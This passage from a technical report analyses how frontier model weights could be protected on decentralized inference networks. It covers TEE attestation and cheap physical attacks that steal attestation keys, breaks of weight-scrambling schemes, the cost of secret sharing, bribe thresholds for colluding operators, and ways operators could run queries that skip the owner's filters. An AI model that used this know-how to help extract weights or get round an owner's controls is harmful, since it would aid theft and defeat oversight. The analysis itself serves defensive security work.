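The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. The owner therefore has to audit the source code and confirm that the running version was built from it, ideally by compiling the code again and comparing the results. The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise, an operator could run one with a known flaw and use the flaw to extract the weights.

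If the hardware is sound, attestation does well on the correctness and control tests. The owner can build its filters and logs into the approved program, and an operator who removed them would change the program's fingerprint and get no key. The owner could also have the program erase the weights unless it received fresh permission every hour, which would let the owner withdraw the model.

A cloud company's key service is a convenient place to keep the decryption key, but anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run its own key server, log every release, and keep the server offline except when a node is starting. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 as requiring a third arrangement, in which the key never leaves a TEE.

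### Speed and suitable machines

Chutes sells access to Kimi K3 on secure hardware, so the overhead is evidently small enough for a commercial service, even with a very large model. Running a model this way depends on GPUs with their own TEEs, such as NVIDIA's H100, which receive encrypted weights and decrypt them internally. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) says that mature support for GPU TEEs is largely confined to NVIDIA's recent server GPUs.

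Without such a GPU, the whole model has to run in the processor's TEE. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that this takes 112 times as long as normal inference. An operator with a gaming GPU therefore can't offer a fast TEE service.

An operator can also attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted. Their paper doesn't cover the links between GPUs. The owner of a frontier model would have to secure those too, since such a model needs many GPUs working together.

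### Why it matters who holds the machine

TEE makers try to protect against an operator who controls all the software on a machine, but not against one who opens the case. Cloud companies rely on guards and locked buildings to prevent that. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, describes six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. On a permissionless network, someone with a motive to open the machine may keep it at home.

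Researchers published three attacks in autumn 2025 that showed how cheap physical tampering can be:

| Attack | Researchers' institutions | Cost of equipment | Technologies affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Tampering with protected memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Theft of a machine's attestation key |
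| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of attestation keys from fully updated machines |

The first two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory (The Hacker News, 2025; Keysight, 2025). TEE.fail extended the attacks to the newer DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) says that hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000.

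The attestation key is the most damaging secret to lose. A thief who has it can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE running the approved program, and the owner's key server would then send that unprotected machine the key that decrypts the weights. The thief already has the encrypted weights, because the network gives them to every node, so one compromised chip could be enough to leak the whole model.

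Chuang and colleagues demonstrated much of this on real software. They broke the protections of dstack, a toolkit from Phala, which also runs one of the inference networks described earlier. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a chatbot interface that passed the checks without any TEE protection. They also extracted a private key from a node of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs, and used it to get the master key that all the network's validators share. An inference network that gives every node the same secret weights would be exposed in the same way.

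WireTap had similar results. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes and could decrypt confidential data from Phala and Secret. According to the Ritual employee's essay, the researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation, and their paper advised against letting arbitrary parties become trusted nodes.

### How the makers and networks replied

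In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says its products are still not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. It lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as affected by the newest attack. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

Intel told the researchers that it couldn't fix existing chips with an update, because the weakness is in how the hardware encrypts memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory can tell when data repeats. Intel's earlier encryption for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB. The server version can protect 1 TB, which is far more useful for AI models.

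Secret Network said that its users and operators didn't need to do anything and that no data or funds were at risk. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions, pointed out that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a lab. The production system restricts who can be an operator in order to avoid physical attacks. This is a fair defence of BuilderNet, but it doesn't apply to a network that lets anyone join from anywhere.

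AMD's newer Zen 5 server chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the machine's own software, but Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a protected program on one. They expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The main response has been to check where a machine is. Some networks are introducing proof that a TEE is in a recognized data centre, or a list of approved individual chips. Intel has also designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets a hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it hadn't been released when the Ritual employee's essay appeared. Both smaller hosting companies and the cloud giants could use it, which would widen the choice of operators.

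But an endorsement only helps if the owner trusts whoever signs it. An anonymous operator could truthfully sign that they control their own machine and still have tampered with it. TEEs therefore seem suited to a network of known data centres run by different companies, rather than one open to strangers. Even then, they would fall short of SL4, which requires the TEE itself to resist physical attacks.

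TEEs have had software flaws too. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Makers can patch many software flaws, but a patch can't recover weights that have already leaked.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a single host compute with encrypted weights without decrypting them. Opening the machine therefore wouldn't reveal the weights, and operators couldn't combine shares to recover them because the weights aren't split between operators.

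A toy version shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 1,009. To encrypt a digit, add a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,009:

2 becomes 2 + 10 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,057.

3 becomes 3 + 20 + 4 × 1,009 = 4,059.

The host multiplies the encrypted numbers and gets 20,526,363. Whoever has the key divides this by 1,009, which leaves a remainder of 276. The last digit of the remainder is 6, which is 2 × 3, although the host never saw the 2 or the 3. Anyone could break a scheme this small, but real ones use much larger numbers.

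The random multiples of 10 are called noise, and they grow with every multiplication, from 10 and 20 to 270 in the example. If the host multiplies the result by the encrypted 2 again, the remainder should be 276 × 12 = 3,312. But this is larger than the key, so dividing by 1,009 leaves 285, which ends in 5 instead of 2. Real systems have to reduce the noise before this happens, using a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A language model needs a long sequence of multiplications, and the host also has to build steps such as softmax from additions and multiplications.

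The model's answers also come out encrypted, so someone has to hold the decryption key. It can't be the customer, because an operator could sign up as one and use the key to decrypt the weights. The owner could split the key among several parties, but this would bring back the collusion threshold. The safest choice is for the owner to keep the key and decrypt each token. This takes little computing power and lets the owner filter and log every answer, but it adds one round trip per token.

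The owner would still have to watch for cheating. A dishonest host could send back an encrypted piece of the weights instead of an answer and have the owner decrypt it. If the owner reveals only one token at a time from a vocabulary of 128,000, each token can leak at most 17 bits. Stealing a trillion weights at 4 bits each would take more than 200 billion tokens, so the owner should have time to notice.

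The main obstacle to using homomorphic encryption is speed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it wasn't mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) still describes it as often too slow for language models that have to respond quickly. SecMoE, which uses some homomorphic encryption, took almost 15 minutes for eight tokens even though its server could read the weights, and encrypting the weights too would make it slower.

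### Scrambling the weights

Another approach aims to use fast, unprotected GPUs without exposing the real weights to them. A small TEE scrambles each weight matrix W by multiplying it by a secret matrix T, then sends WT to the GPU. The GPU does the heavy multiplication, calculating XWT for an input X, and the TEE multiplies the result by T⁻¹ to get XW.

The correction has to take much less computation than the original multiplication, or there is no benefit in moving the multiplication outside the TEE. Designers therefore use simple operations, such as reordering the columns of the matrix or multiplying each by a different number. Inference with LoRO, which adds a mask with a simple structure to the weights, takes only 1.49 times as long as normal inference.

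Simple operations leave patterns that a thief can use. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *Game of Arrows* (2025), tested five such schemes on models that companies might build by further training a public model. Further training usually changes the direction of each column only slightly. For example, if a public model has a column (3.1, 3.9) and the private version has (3, 4), doubling the private column gives (6, 8), which still points in almost the same direction as the public one. Wang and colleagues undid the scrambling with over 98% accuracy by matching these directions.

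They then proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each. They argued that undoing this was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography. Liu and colleagues found errors in this argument in 2026 and broke the scheme. Every column contained some of the same vector, so they could detect it from the whole matrix. They matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly, and their copies of three text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals 94% to 99.5% of the time.

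Using more secret vectors helped somewhat. A recovered text classifier agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs with 64 vectors and on 48% with 512. But the attack still matched nearly all the columns, and each extra vector adds to the TEE's computation.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven such schemes are built from the same four basic operations. Most, including LoRO, use only one of the four, while ArrowCloak combines three. One general attack worked on all six configurations they tried. The copied models averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for a thief with the real weights and 63% for one with only the public model and a little training data.

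The largest model in that test had 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger scheme that reduced the copies to about 62%, but didn't test it against an attack designed for it. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, an owner shouldn't rely on the new scheme yet.

A frontier model trained from scratch has no public relative to compare it with, which would block the direction-matching attacks but not the one that Saini and colleagues found. Some systems also hide the activations they send to the GPU by adding random noise. Computing the effect of fresh noise every time would be slow, so these systems prepare a small set of noise vectors in advance and reuse them in different mixtures. The reuse leaves a pattern, much as reusing a Beaver triple does in MPC. Saini and colleagues used this pattern to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model in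 about six minutes, and found that the attack scaled to models with 405 billion parameters.

Researchers might yet find a scheme that is both fast and safe. *SLIM*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues that proposes a new scheme, says existing ones are either secure but slow or fast but insecure. All of these schemes also rely on a TEE to keep the scrambling secret, so a stranger who can open the TEE doesn't need to break the scrambling.

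### Combining secure hardware with splitting

Adding operators makes it easier to check answers but harder to keep weights secret, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out. If ten operators run the same query, one honest operator is enough to show that something is wrong, but one broken TEE can leak the weights if all ten hold them. The essay suggests adding MPC, so that no single machine has the whole secret.

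Suppose each of 200 TEEs has a 1% chance of being broken in a year. If every TEE holds the whole model, the chance of theft that year is 87%. If the nodes instead form 66 groups of three, and a thief needs to break two TEEs in the same group, the chance falls to about 2%. These figures assume that break-ins are independent, which is optimistic. One flaw in a widely used chip or in the approved program could expose many nodes at once, and one person could own several nodes.

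TEEs could also fix some weaknesses of secret sharing by making nodes delete their old shares and follow the protocol, as long as the hardware stayed secure. But they wouldn't reduce the number of messages nodes exchange, so generating each token would still take minutes over the internet.

Secret-sharing only the decryption key would take less computation. A node would need shares from several key servers before it could start, so a thief who broke into one server could not recover the key. But each node would still decrypt the whole model to run it, so breaking any one node's TEE would expose all the weights.

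Putting plaintext sharding inside TEEs looks more promising. The owner could split the model into 20 parts and let each TEE decrypt only one. Intel's attestations identify the individual processor, so the key server could refuse to give the same chip the key to a second part. A stolen attestation key should then expose only one part of the model. The TEEs could also encrypt the activations they send each other and delete the matrices that nodes must discard in Unextractable Protocol Models.

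A thief would need to break at least 20 TEEs, one for each part. This is an improvement, but the same equipment would work on one machine after another, and the thief could buy 20 suitable servers and join the network, so the owner would still want to know who the operators were. Speed would be tolerable if the nodes were close together. Twenty hops of 10 ms add 0.2 seconds per token, which is about the slowest speed acceptable for a chatbot, while hops of 50 ms add a second.

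The table compares the methods when one thing goes wrong:

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What one failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in each TEE | No operator can break the hardware or the approved program | Server GPUs with TEEs; fast enough to sell | The whole model, if one TEE breaks |
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption holds and the host never gets the key | Too slow for a chatbot; the owner must decrypt every token | The whole model, if the key leaks |
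| Scrambled weights | The TEE holds and the scrambling leaves no useful pattern | As little as 1.49 times the normal running time | Most or all of the model, if either assumption fails |
| One part of the model in each TEE | No thief can break a TEE for every part | An extra network hop for each part | One part, if one TEE breaks |
| MPC between TEEs | Fewer TEEs break than the collusion threshold | Minutes per token over the internet | Nothing about the weights, if one TEE breaks |

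## What operators are paid, and what it would cost to make them collude

A thief who wants to buy a piece of a model from an operator has to offer more than the operator expects to lose by selling it. That loss depends on how much the operator earns honestly, how large a deposit they have posted, and how likely the model's owner is to catch them.

### What honest work pays

The people and companies who might run nodes have very different costs and habits:

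| | Volunteers | Token-paid operators | Commercial data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Gaming GPUs they already own | Anything from a gaming GPU to a rack of B300s | Large clusters of server GPUs |
| Power | Household electricity | Household or industrial electricity | Industrial electricity, plus cooling |
| Bandwidth | Median download speed of 703 Mbit/s in Pluralis's run | Home broadband to data-centre lines | Fast links between machines in one building |
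| Uptime | About 15 departures a day in Pluralis's run | A network called Gonka removes operators who miss over 10% of requests | Permanent staff and backup power |

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) points out that the extra cost of joining a network with an idle GPU is mostly electricity. A 350-watt card costs about 5 cents an hour to run at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even very low pay can be worthwhile. But the paper's proposed network would start with models that fit on one consumer GPU, and would keep sensitive jobs off outsiders' machines until secure hardware matures.

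Operators with expensive hardware need substantial income, and customers don't provide much of it yet. On Akash, the rental market, 58 providers shared $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4,400 each, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Tenants used an average of 84 of the network's 334 GPUs. The revenue comes to 35 cents per GPU-hour across all 334, including some from other kinds of computing. That covers electricity but is a poor return on a server GPU. On io.net, an H100 rents for about $2.49 an hour, according to the company's guide *Inference cost per token provider comparison and optimization*.

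Chutes has more customers. They paid it about $441,000 a month between January and August 2026, according to DefiLlama (2026), a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects. Chutes gets more of its support from newly issued coins. Bittensor issues about 3,600 TAO coins a day, which *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) valued at roughly $1.2 million, and 128 services called subnets compete for them. Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026) estimated that Chutes attracted $52 million of these coins a year, which is about ten times its customer revenue on DefiLlama's figures, or 22 to 40 times on Pine Analytics' own lower estimate of that revenue.

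Pine Analytics calculated that Chutes would have to charge about $1.41 per million tokens without the subsidy. Together.ai, a conventional company, charged $0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B. The calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats the whole subsidy as a cost of running the service. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reported that in April, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the rewards meant for their miners, so Bittensor may be paying some operators more than it needs to.

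Gonka, which serves open models such as MiniMax M2.7, also pays operators mostly in new coins. Gonka's *Rewards* gives a starting rate of 323,000 coins per epoch (about a day), shared according to computing power. DEX Screener's *Wrapped Gonka* showed a tradable version of the coin at $0.16, which would make the daily reward worth about $52,000. But traders exchanged only $38,000 worth in a day, so the operators couldn't all have sold their coins at that price. Gonka's *FAQ* says that no exchange lists the coin and warns of fakes, so even the $0.16 price is doubtful.

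Commercial data centres have no such trouble finding customers. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had almost no spare capacity (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). That is about 10,000 times what Akash's providers earned in the previous quarter.

### What secret-shared answers would cost

Honest operation pays, then, but mainly for people with idle hardware or a share of a subsidy. Secret sharing would make it much more expensive, because each party needs a lot of hardware that does nothing while messages cross the network. Here is a rough estimate for a trillion-parameter model, on these assumptions:

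- Three parties each hold 16 TB of shares on 167 GPUs with 96 GB of memory.
- A GPU costs $2.25 an hour, as at Private Chutes, so all 501 cost $1,127 an hour.
- Each token takes 8,000 rounds.
- Each pass serves 128 customers and gives each of them one token.
- Computing, data transfer, preprocessing and attention caches are free.

| RTT between the parties | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
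|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,152 | $980,000 |
| 1 ms | 57,600 | $19,600 |
| 10 microseconds | 5.76 million | $196 |

Pine Analytics gives a price of $0.40 to $0.80 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. If the parties were in different countries, secret sharing would therefore cost over a million times as much as an ordinary API.

Even with all three parties in one building, it would cost at least 245 times as much, and far more once computing is included. One FuseFSS pass through LLaMA-7B used about 15 GPU-seconds, including the dealer's work. At $2.25 per GPU-hour, that is about $9,400 per million passes, for a model with less than 1% of the parameters. Serving many customers in each pass would reduce this a lot. For comparison, SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* (2026) puts the hardware cost of running gpt-oss-120b normally at 1.1 cents per million input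 and output tokens combined.

### Why deposits don't protect secrets

Many networks make operators post a stake, a deposit that the network can confiscate, or "slash", if they misbehave. Cosmos' *x/slashing*, part of the documentation for a popular blockchain toolkit, describes slashing as a penalty for any "attributable action", meaning one that the network can trace to a particular operator.

A network can easily identify which nodes are offline. Aethir's *Slashing Mechanism* explains that Aethir, a GPU network, requires every node to send a message each minute and penalizes nodes that stop sending them. Wrong answers can also be traced to a node if another node can repeat the calculation. Gonka's *Collateral* lists invalid inference and downtime as the only grounds for slashing.

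An operator can copy their shares of the weights onto a USB drive and sell them while their node stays online and keeps returning correct answers. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* argues that checking answers gets relatively cheaper as a network grows, but even a perfect record of correct answers wouldn't show that the operator hadn't copied the weights.

The owner also can't see operators combining their shares. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) note in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that whoever dealt the shares can't detect this, let alone prove it to a judge, without access to the operators' private messages. A later paper announced by the cryptography association IACR (2025) describes such leaks as often impossible to detect.

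An owner might discover a theft because the stolen model turns up somewhere. By then the operator may have withdrawn the deposit, since Gonka returns it about a day after a request unless the network has changed the default. Gonka also pays out each reward evenly over about 180 days, so a long-standing operator is still owed roughly 90 days' income. The listed penalties cover the deposit and the current epoch's rewards but not this unpaid income. An owner would want the network to hold deposits for longer and extend the penalties to unpaid rewards.

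Deposits in a network's own token are an unreliable deterrent. Chutes' token lost 35% of its value in the 30 days to late November 2026. When the AI lab Covenant left Bittensor in April, Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 24% within hours. News that a network had leaked a frontier model would presumably cause at least as large a fall, so the deposit would lose value just when the network tried to confiscate it.

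### The smallest bribe that could work

Suppose operator i has posted a stake Sᵢ, would lose future income Fᵢ if expelled, and has a probability pᵢ of getting caught. A purely selfish operator accepts any bribe above pᵢ(Sᵢ + Fᵢ). If the thief needs k colluders, the minimum total bribe is

B = p₁(S₁ + F₁) + … + pₖ(Sₖ + Fₖ).

If the chance of detection is zero, so is B, however large the deposits are. Any payment that covers the operators' trouble is enough.

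If the chance of detection is 10%, the bribe depends on how much the operators have at stake. The table assumes that each operator earns $2.25 per GPU-hour all year, has deposited half a year's income, and would lose a full year's income if caught. The GPU counts are for a trillion-parameter model.

| Arrangement | GPUs per operator | Income per year | Colluders needed | Minimum bribe, in total |
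|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext sharding, 20 parts | 1 | $20,000 | 20 | $59,000 |
| Secret sharing, any 2 of 3 parties | 167 | $3.3 million | 2 | $990,000 |
| Secret sharing, all 10 parties | 84 | $1.7 million | 10 | $2.5 million |

Labs rarely publish what a frontier model costs to train, but renting 20,000 H100s for 100 days at io.net's price would cost about $120 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The bribes in the table range from 0.05% to about 2% of that.

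These minimum bribes are probably overestimates, because an expelled operator still has the GPUs. *A Decentralized Network for High Efficiency AI Compute* (Matveeva, 2026) advertises Gonka to operators as requiring no exclusivity or long-term commitment. An operator who can move to another network the next day loses only the difference in pay. Volunteers have no deposit or income to lose, so by this formula they would accept a bribe of almost nothing even if the owner were certain to catch them.

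Real operators may well ask for more than the minimum, though. Many wouldn't sell at any price, and those who would might guess what the model is worth and demand a share. When all ten parties have to agree, the last one to do so can ask for a great deal. The thief also risks approaching someone who reports the plan to the model's owner.

Larger deposits could close the gap in theory. To raise the minimum bribe to $120 million at 10% detection, each operator would have to stand to lose:

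- $600 million if the thief needs two colluders
- $120 million if the thief needs ten
- $60 million if the thief needs twenty

Chutes' circulating tokens were worth about $70 million in total in late November. An operator able to risk $600 million would have to be a large company, and would expect a return on the money it tied up. At 5%, that would be $30 million a year per operator.

Raising the chance of detection might be cheaper. An owner could give each group of nodes a slightly different version of the weights, then trace a leaked copy to its group. But if any two of three parties can leak the model, punishing the whole group would punish an honest operator too. And if a buyer only used the model privately, the owner might never get a copy to examine.

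### Choosing operators at random

A network can make the thief's job harder by picking the members of each group, or committee, at random. Suppose 10% of all operators are corrupt and would pool their shares. A three-party committee leaks the weights if at least two of its members are corrupt, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

This is tolerable for one committee but not for many. If the network draws 100 independent committees for the same model, the chance that at least one leaks is

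1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰ = 0.94, or 94%.

A network might draw that many committees to serve more customers or to replace members regularly. At 1 Gbit/s, sending a new member its 16 TB of shares would take about 36 hours, so weekly replacement is more realistic than daily. The hundredth committee would then start work a little under two years after the first. Replacing committees gives a thief less time to find and approach the current members, but each new draw gives the corrupt operators another chance to be placed on the same committee.

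Larger thresholds help enormously, especially when every member has to collude:

| Committee | 10% corrupt: one committee leaks | 10% corrupt: at least one of 100 leaks | 30% corrupt: one committee leaks | 30% corrupt: at least one of 100 leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members, any 2 can leak | 2.8% | 94% | 22% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 members, any 6 can leak | 0.015% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 99% |
| 10 members, only all 10 can leak | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 170,000 | 0.06% |

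A committee that needs every member online is less reliable than a single node, and it requires extra hardware and messages. If ten nodes are each online 95% of the time and fail independently, the committee can operate only about 60% of the time. Raising each node's uptime to 99% would bring the committee's to about 90%, but would rule out most home computers.

The 30% columns matter because the draw picks nodes, and one person can own many nodes. Someone who owned 30% of them could wait for a favourable draw and wouldn't need to bribe anyone. In Bittensor's subnets, the richest 1% of wallets held a median of 90% of the stake and collected a median of 24% of the rewards, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025). One person can also own several wallets, so the real concentration may be higher.

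### What refreshing the shares fixes

Refreshing the shares stops a thief from combining shares copied at different times. It also stops corrupt members of successive committees from combining their shares.

The parties can generate the random numbers for a refresh from a short shared seed instead of sending them, but each party must still rewrite all 16 TB, which takes almost half an hour at 10 GB per second. A weekly refresh seems practical, while an hourly one would take much of the machines' time.

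Refreshing shares does not stop two current members from pooling theirs between refreshes. If operators keep their old shares, a thief can also buy a matching set long after they have left the network, when they have no deposit or income to lose.

*CrudiTEE* (2024), a design for cryptocurrency wallets, pays a bounty to anyone who proves that they have obtained some of a key's shares, then immediately invalidates all the current shares and replaces them. This could work for a model while a thief still has too few shares to recover the weights. Once the thief has recovered them, the model's owner can't change the stolen copy, whereas a wallet's owner can move the money to a new key.

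### Paying operators to report each other

A reward for informers could be powerful because it only has to exceed one colluder's share of the bribe, not the value of the whole model. In the ten-party example, each operator has deposited about $830,000. An informer who received the other nine deposits would get $7.5 million, compared with a minimum bribe of about $250,000. The reward shouldn't be larger than those nine deposits, or someone who owned all ten nodes could make money by reporting themselves.

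*Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) uses this idea to protect a secret, split into shares, that could be used to steal an application's coins. Someone has to assemble the secret before stealing anything, and that person can instead report it and collect all the deposits. If reporting always pays better than stealing, no colluder should trust another enough to hand over a share.

Proving that a particular operator colluded is harder. An informer could show the owner a share that only another operator should have, but a thief who has recovered the whole secret may be able to work out everyone's shares and frame innocent operators. For this reason, *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) rules out using a participant's private data as proof against them. If three parties each hold two of the three shares, every share also has two legitimate holders, so a leaked share wouldn't show which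 of them leaked it.

Colluders can also run MPC among themselves to extract what they want from their shares without showing each other anything, just as the network does when it answers a query. Dziembowski and colleagues prevent this by requiring a huge number of hash calculations to recover the secret. Hashes are quick on one machine but very slow in MPC, so one of the colluders has to compute them outside MPC and thereby obtains proof that the others colluded. The scheme also prevents false accusations, but it doesn't help if one person controls enough shares to recover the secret alone.

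This scheme seems a poor fit for secret-shared inference, which requires nodes to compute with their shares in MPC. If it blocks the thieves' MPC, it would probably block the network's too. It could still protect a decryption key that nodes need only at start-up. Dziembowski and colleagues also designed it for secrets that become public after a time, such as sealed bids. Operators' deposits stay locked until then, which could be years for model weights.

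Colluders can use deposits of their own to deter informing, which Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, call smart collusion. Before sharing anything, the colluders all pay into a contract that destroys their money if anybody informs. If reports are anonymous, the contract can destroy everyone's deposit. *Economically Viable Randomness* argues that a side contract can't make informers give up their reward, but this contract can still deter them if the deposit they would lose is larger than the reward.

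Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reward scheme can deter colluders who can post large enough counter-deposits. If recovering the secret takes t colluders and the network holds a deposit D from each operator, a counter-deposit of (t − 1)D per colluder defeats any scheme. They also construct a scheme that withstands counter-deposits up to roughly that size.

In the ten-party example, each colluder would therefore have to put up about $7.5 million. They would get it back if everyone kept quiet, so a rich thief could lend them the money and lose little more than the interest. When two of three parties are enough, t − 1 is 1 and the colluders only have to match the network's own deposit, so rewards are much more useful with a high threshold. Keeping the offer open for years would also help, because the colluders would have to leave their money locked up for as long as someone could still inform.

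### A few named operators

The owner could instead contract with three or more established companies and give each a share of the weights. These companies would have far more to lose than an anonymous operator. CoreWeave's second-quarter revenue works out to about $10 billion a year. If getting caught would cost a company of that size a tenth of its annual revenue, or $1 billion, and the chance of detection were 10%, the minimum bribe would be about $100 million. Bribing two such companies would cost about $200 million, more than the $120 million it might cost to train the model.

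The chance of detection should be higher too. A contract can require access logs, outside audits and background checks, and it gives the owner someone to sue. Prosecutors can identify the people involved. None of these measures can prove that a company hasn't copied its shares, but copying is harder to keep secret when a whole company has to hide it than when one person does.

The thief might instead bribe one engineer with access to the machines, who might accept a few hundred thousand dollars and would risk a salary and perhaps prison rather than a billion dollars. Each company would therefore need the controls that RAND recommends for AI labs, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the shares. If two companies each required two people to approve access, the thief would have to recruit at least four employees across competing firms.

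For the trillion-parameter model, three companies would need 501 GPUs at about $9.9 million a year. The ordinary 4-bit model would fit on six GPUs, at about $118,000 a year. Audits and legal work would add to the cost. A lab could probably afford this, but one three-party group would produce very few tokens.

Using companies from different countries would make it harder for one government to demand the whole model, but the shares would be further apart, so each token would take minutes. The companies could rent space in the same building, but then police from one country could seize all the machines at once. A compromise would be to use sites on either side of a border, close enough for a 1 ms round trip, where each token would take about 8 seconds. The companies could avoid most of the delay by each holding one plaintext part in secure hardware, but they would then have to rely on that hardware.

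Such a consortium is decentralized in that no single company can read the weights. It is otherwise much less decentralized than Chutes or Petals, because the owner decides who may join and strangers can't contribute GPUs. It would also give up the cheap idle hardware that makes volunteer networks attractive, and in practice would look much like an ordinary cloud contract with three suppliers instead of one.

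## Whether such networks would spread withheld models

A decentralized network could help a withheld model spread in three ways. An owner might place its weights on a network that fails to protect them. A thief might use a network to run weights stolen elsewhere. Or the members of a network might train or host a capable model together, so that nobody could withdraw it. How much harm the network does depends on what would have happened without it, because models also leak from ordinary companies and open models keep catching up.

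### Leaks from copies that owners hand out

The best-known leak of model weights involved no decentralized network. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the full model was online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from the office of US Senator Josh Hawley. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also leaked. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it but couldn't help recover it.

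Mistral's leak came from someone at a company that already had a copy, and LLaMA's probably did too. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that owners should worry about how many outsiders hold the weights, as well as about hackers.

Two incidents at Anthropic in 2026 were less serious because no weights got out. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April never had a copy of it. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but a security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. A month earlier, a packaging mistake had exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but not the model's weights (Fortune, 2026).

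An owner that runs its own service can let thousands of people use a model without giving any of them the weights. If it puts the model on a decentralized network, the node operators could leak the weights too. Splitting or encrypting the weights means that several operators would have to cooperate, or one would have to break the hardware's security, but the owner still takes on a new risk.

### Using the model without taking it

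Operators could misuse a secret-shared model without reconstructing the weights. Suppose ten operators hold the shares, and the owner is supposed to filter every prompt before it reaches them. If all ten accept a prompt that skipped the filter, their machines will compute the answer as usual. No operator has to reveal its share to anyone, and each can charge again for the next query.

Unfiltered access could be easier to arrange than a theft. An operator who would never sell the weights might accept a small extra payment to run unfiltered queries, and since the prompt also arrives in shares, the operator couldn't tell whether the request was harmful. A bug in software that all ten nodes run could open them to unfiltered prompts without any operator's consent. At 400 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take about 33 hours, which a patient attacker could tolerate. Operators who hold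 parts of the weights in plaintext could run unfiltered queries at normal speed.

An owner can try to prevent this by requiring its approval for each query. Its server would filter prompts and sign the ones it approves, and the nodes would refuse any prompt without a valid signature. In a committee where all ten members must take part, one honest node can block an unapproved prompt. In PUMA's three-party scheme, any two operators hold all the shares, so the third can't stop them by refusing. The signature keeps customers from bypassing the filter, but it doesn't stop a group of operators large enough to steal the model.

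Short-lived keys work only with secure hardware, which can erase the weights when the owner's permission runs out. A share in ordinary memory does not expire, and operators can keep their old shares after a refresh.

The strongest option is for the owner to keep a part of the model that the others can't do without. If the owner is one of the ten parties in an all-but-one protocol, the other nine can neither run the model nor recover the weights, even if they all collude. But the owner would need 84 GPUs for its share of a trillion-parameter model and only six to run the whole model without the protocol, so running it alone would be cheaper. Keeping a few layers of a plaintext model takes much less hardware, but a thief might be able to train replacements for them.

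| Safeguard | What the owner has to keep running | What happens if the owner withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approval of each prompt | A server that filters and signs prompts | Honest nodes stop at the next query; a large enough group of colluders can carry on |
| Keys that expire every hour | A key server that every node can reach | Nodes stop within an hour, unless someone has broken their hardware |
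| The owner's own share in ten-party MPC | 84 GPUs, online for every token | All use stops at once |
| A few layers of a plaintext model | A few GPUs, online for every token | Use stops until someone replaces the missing layers |

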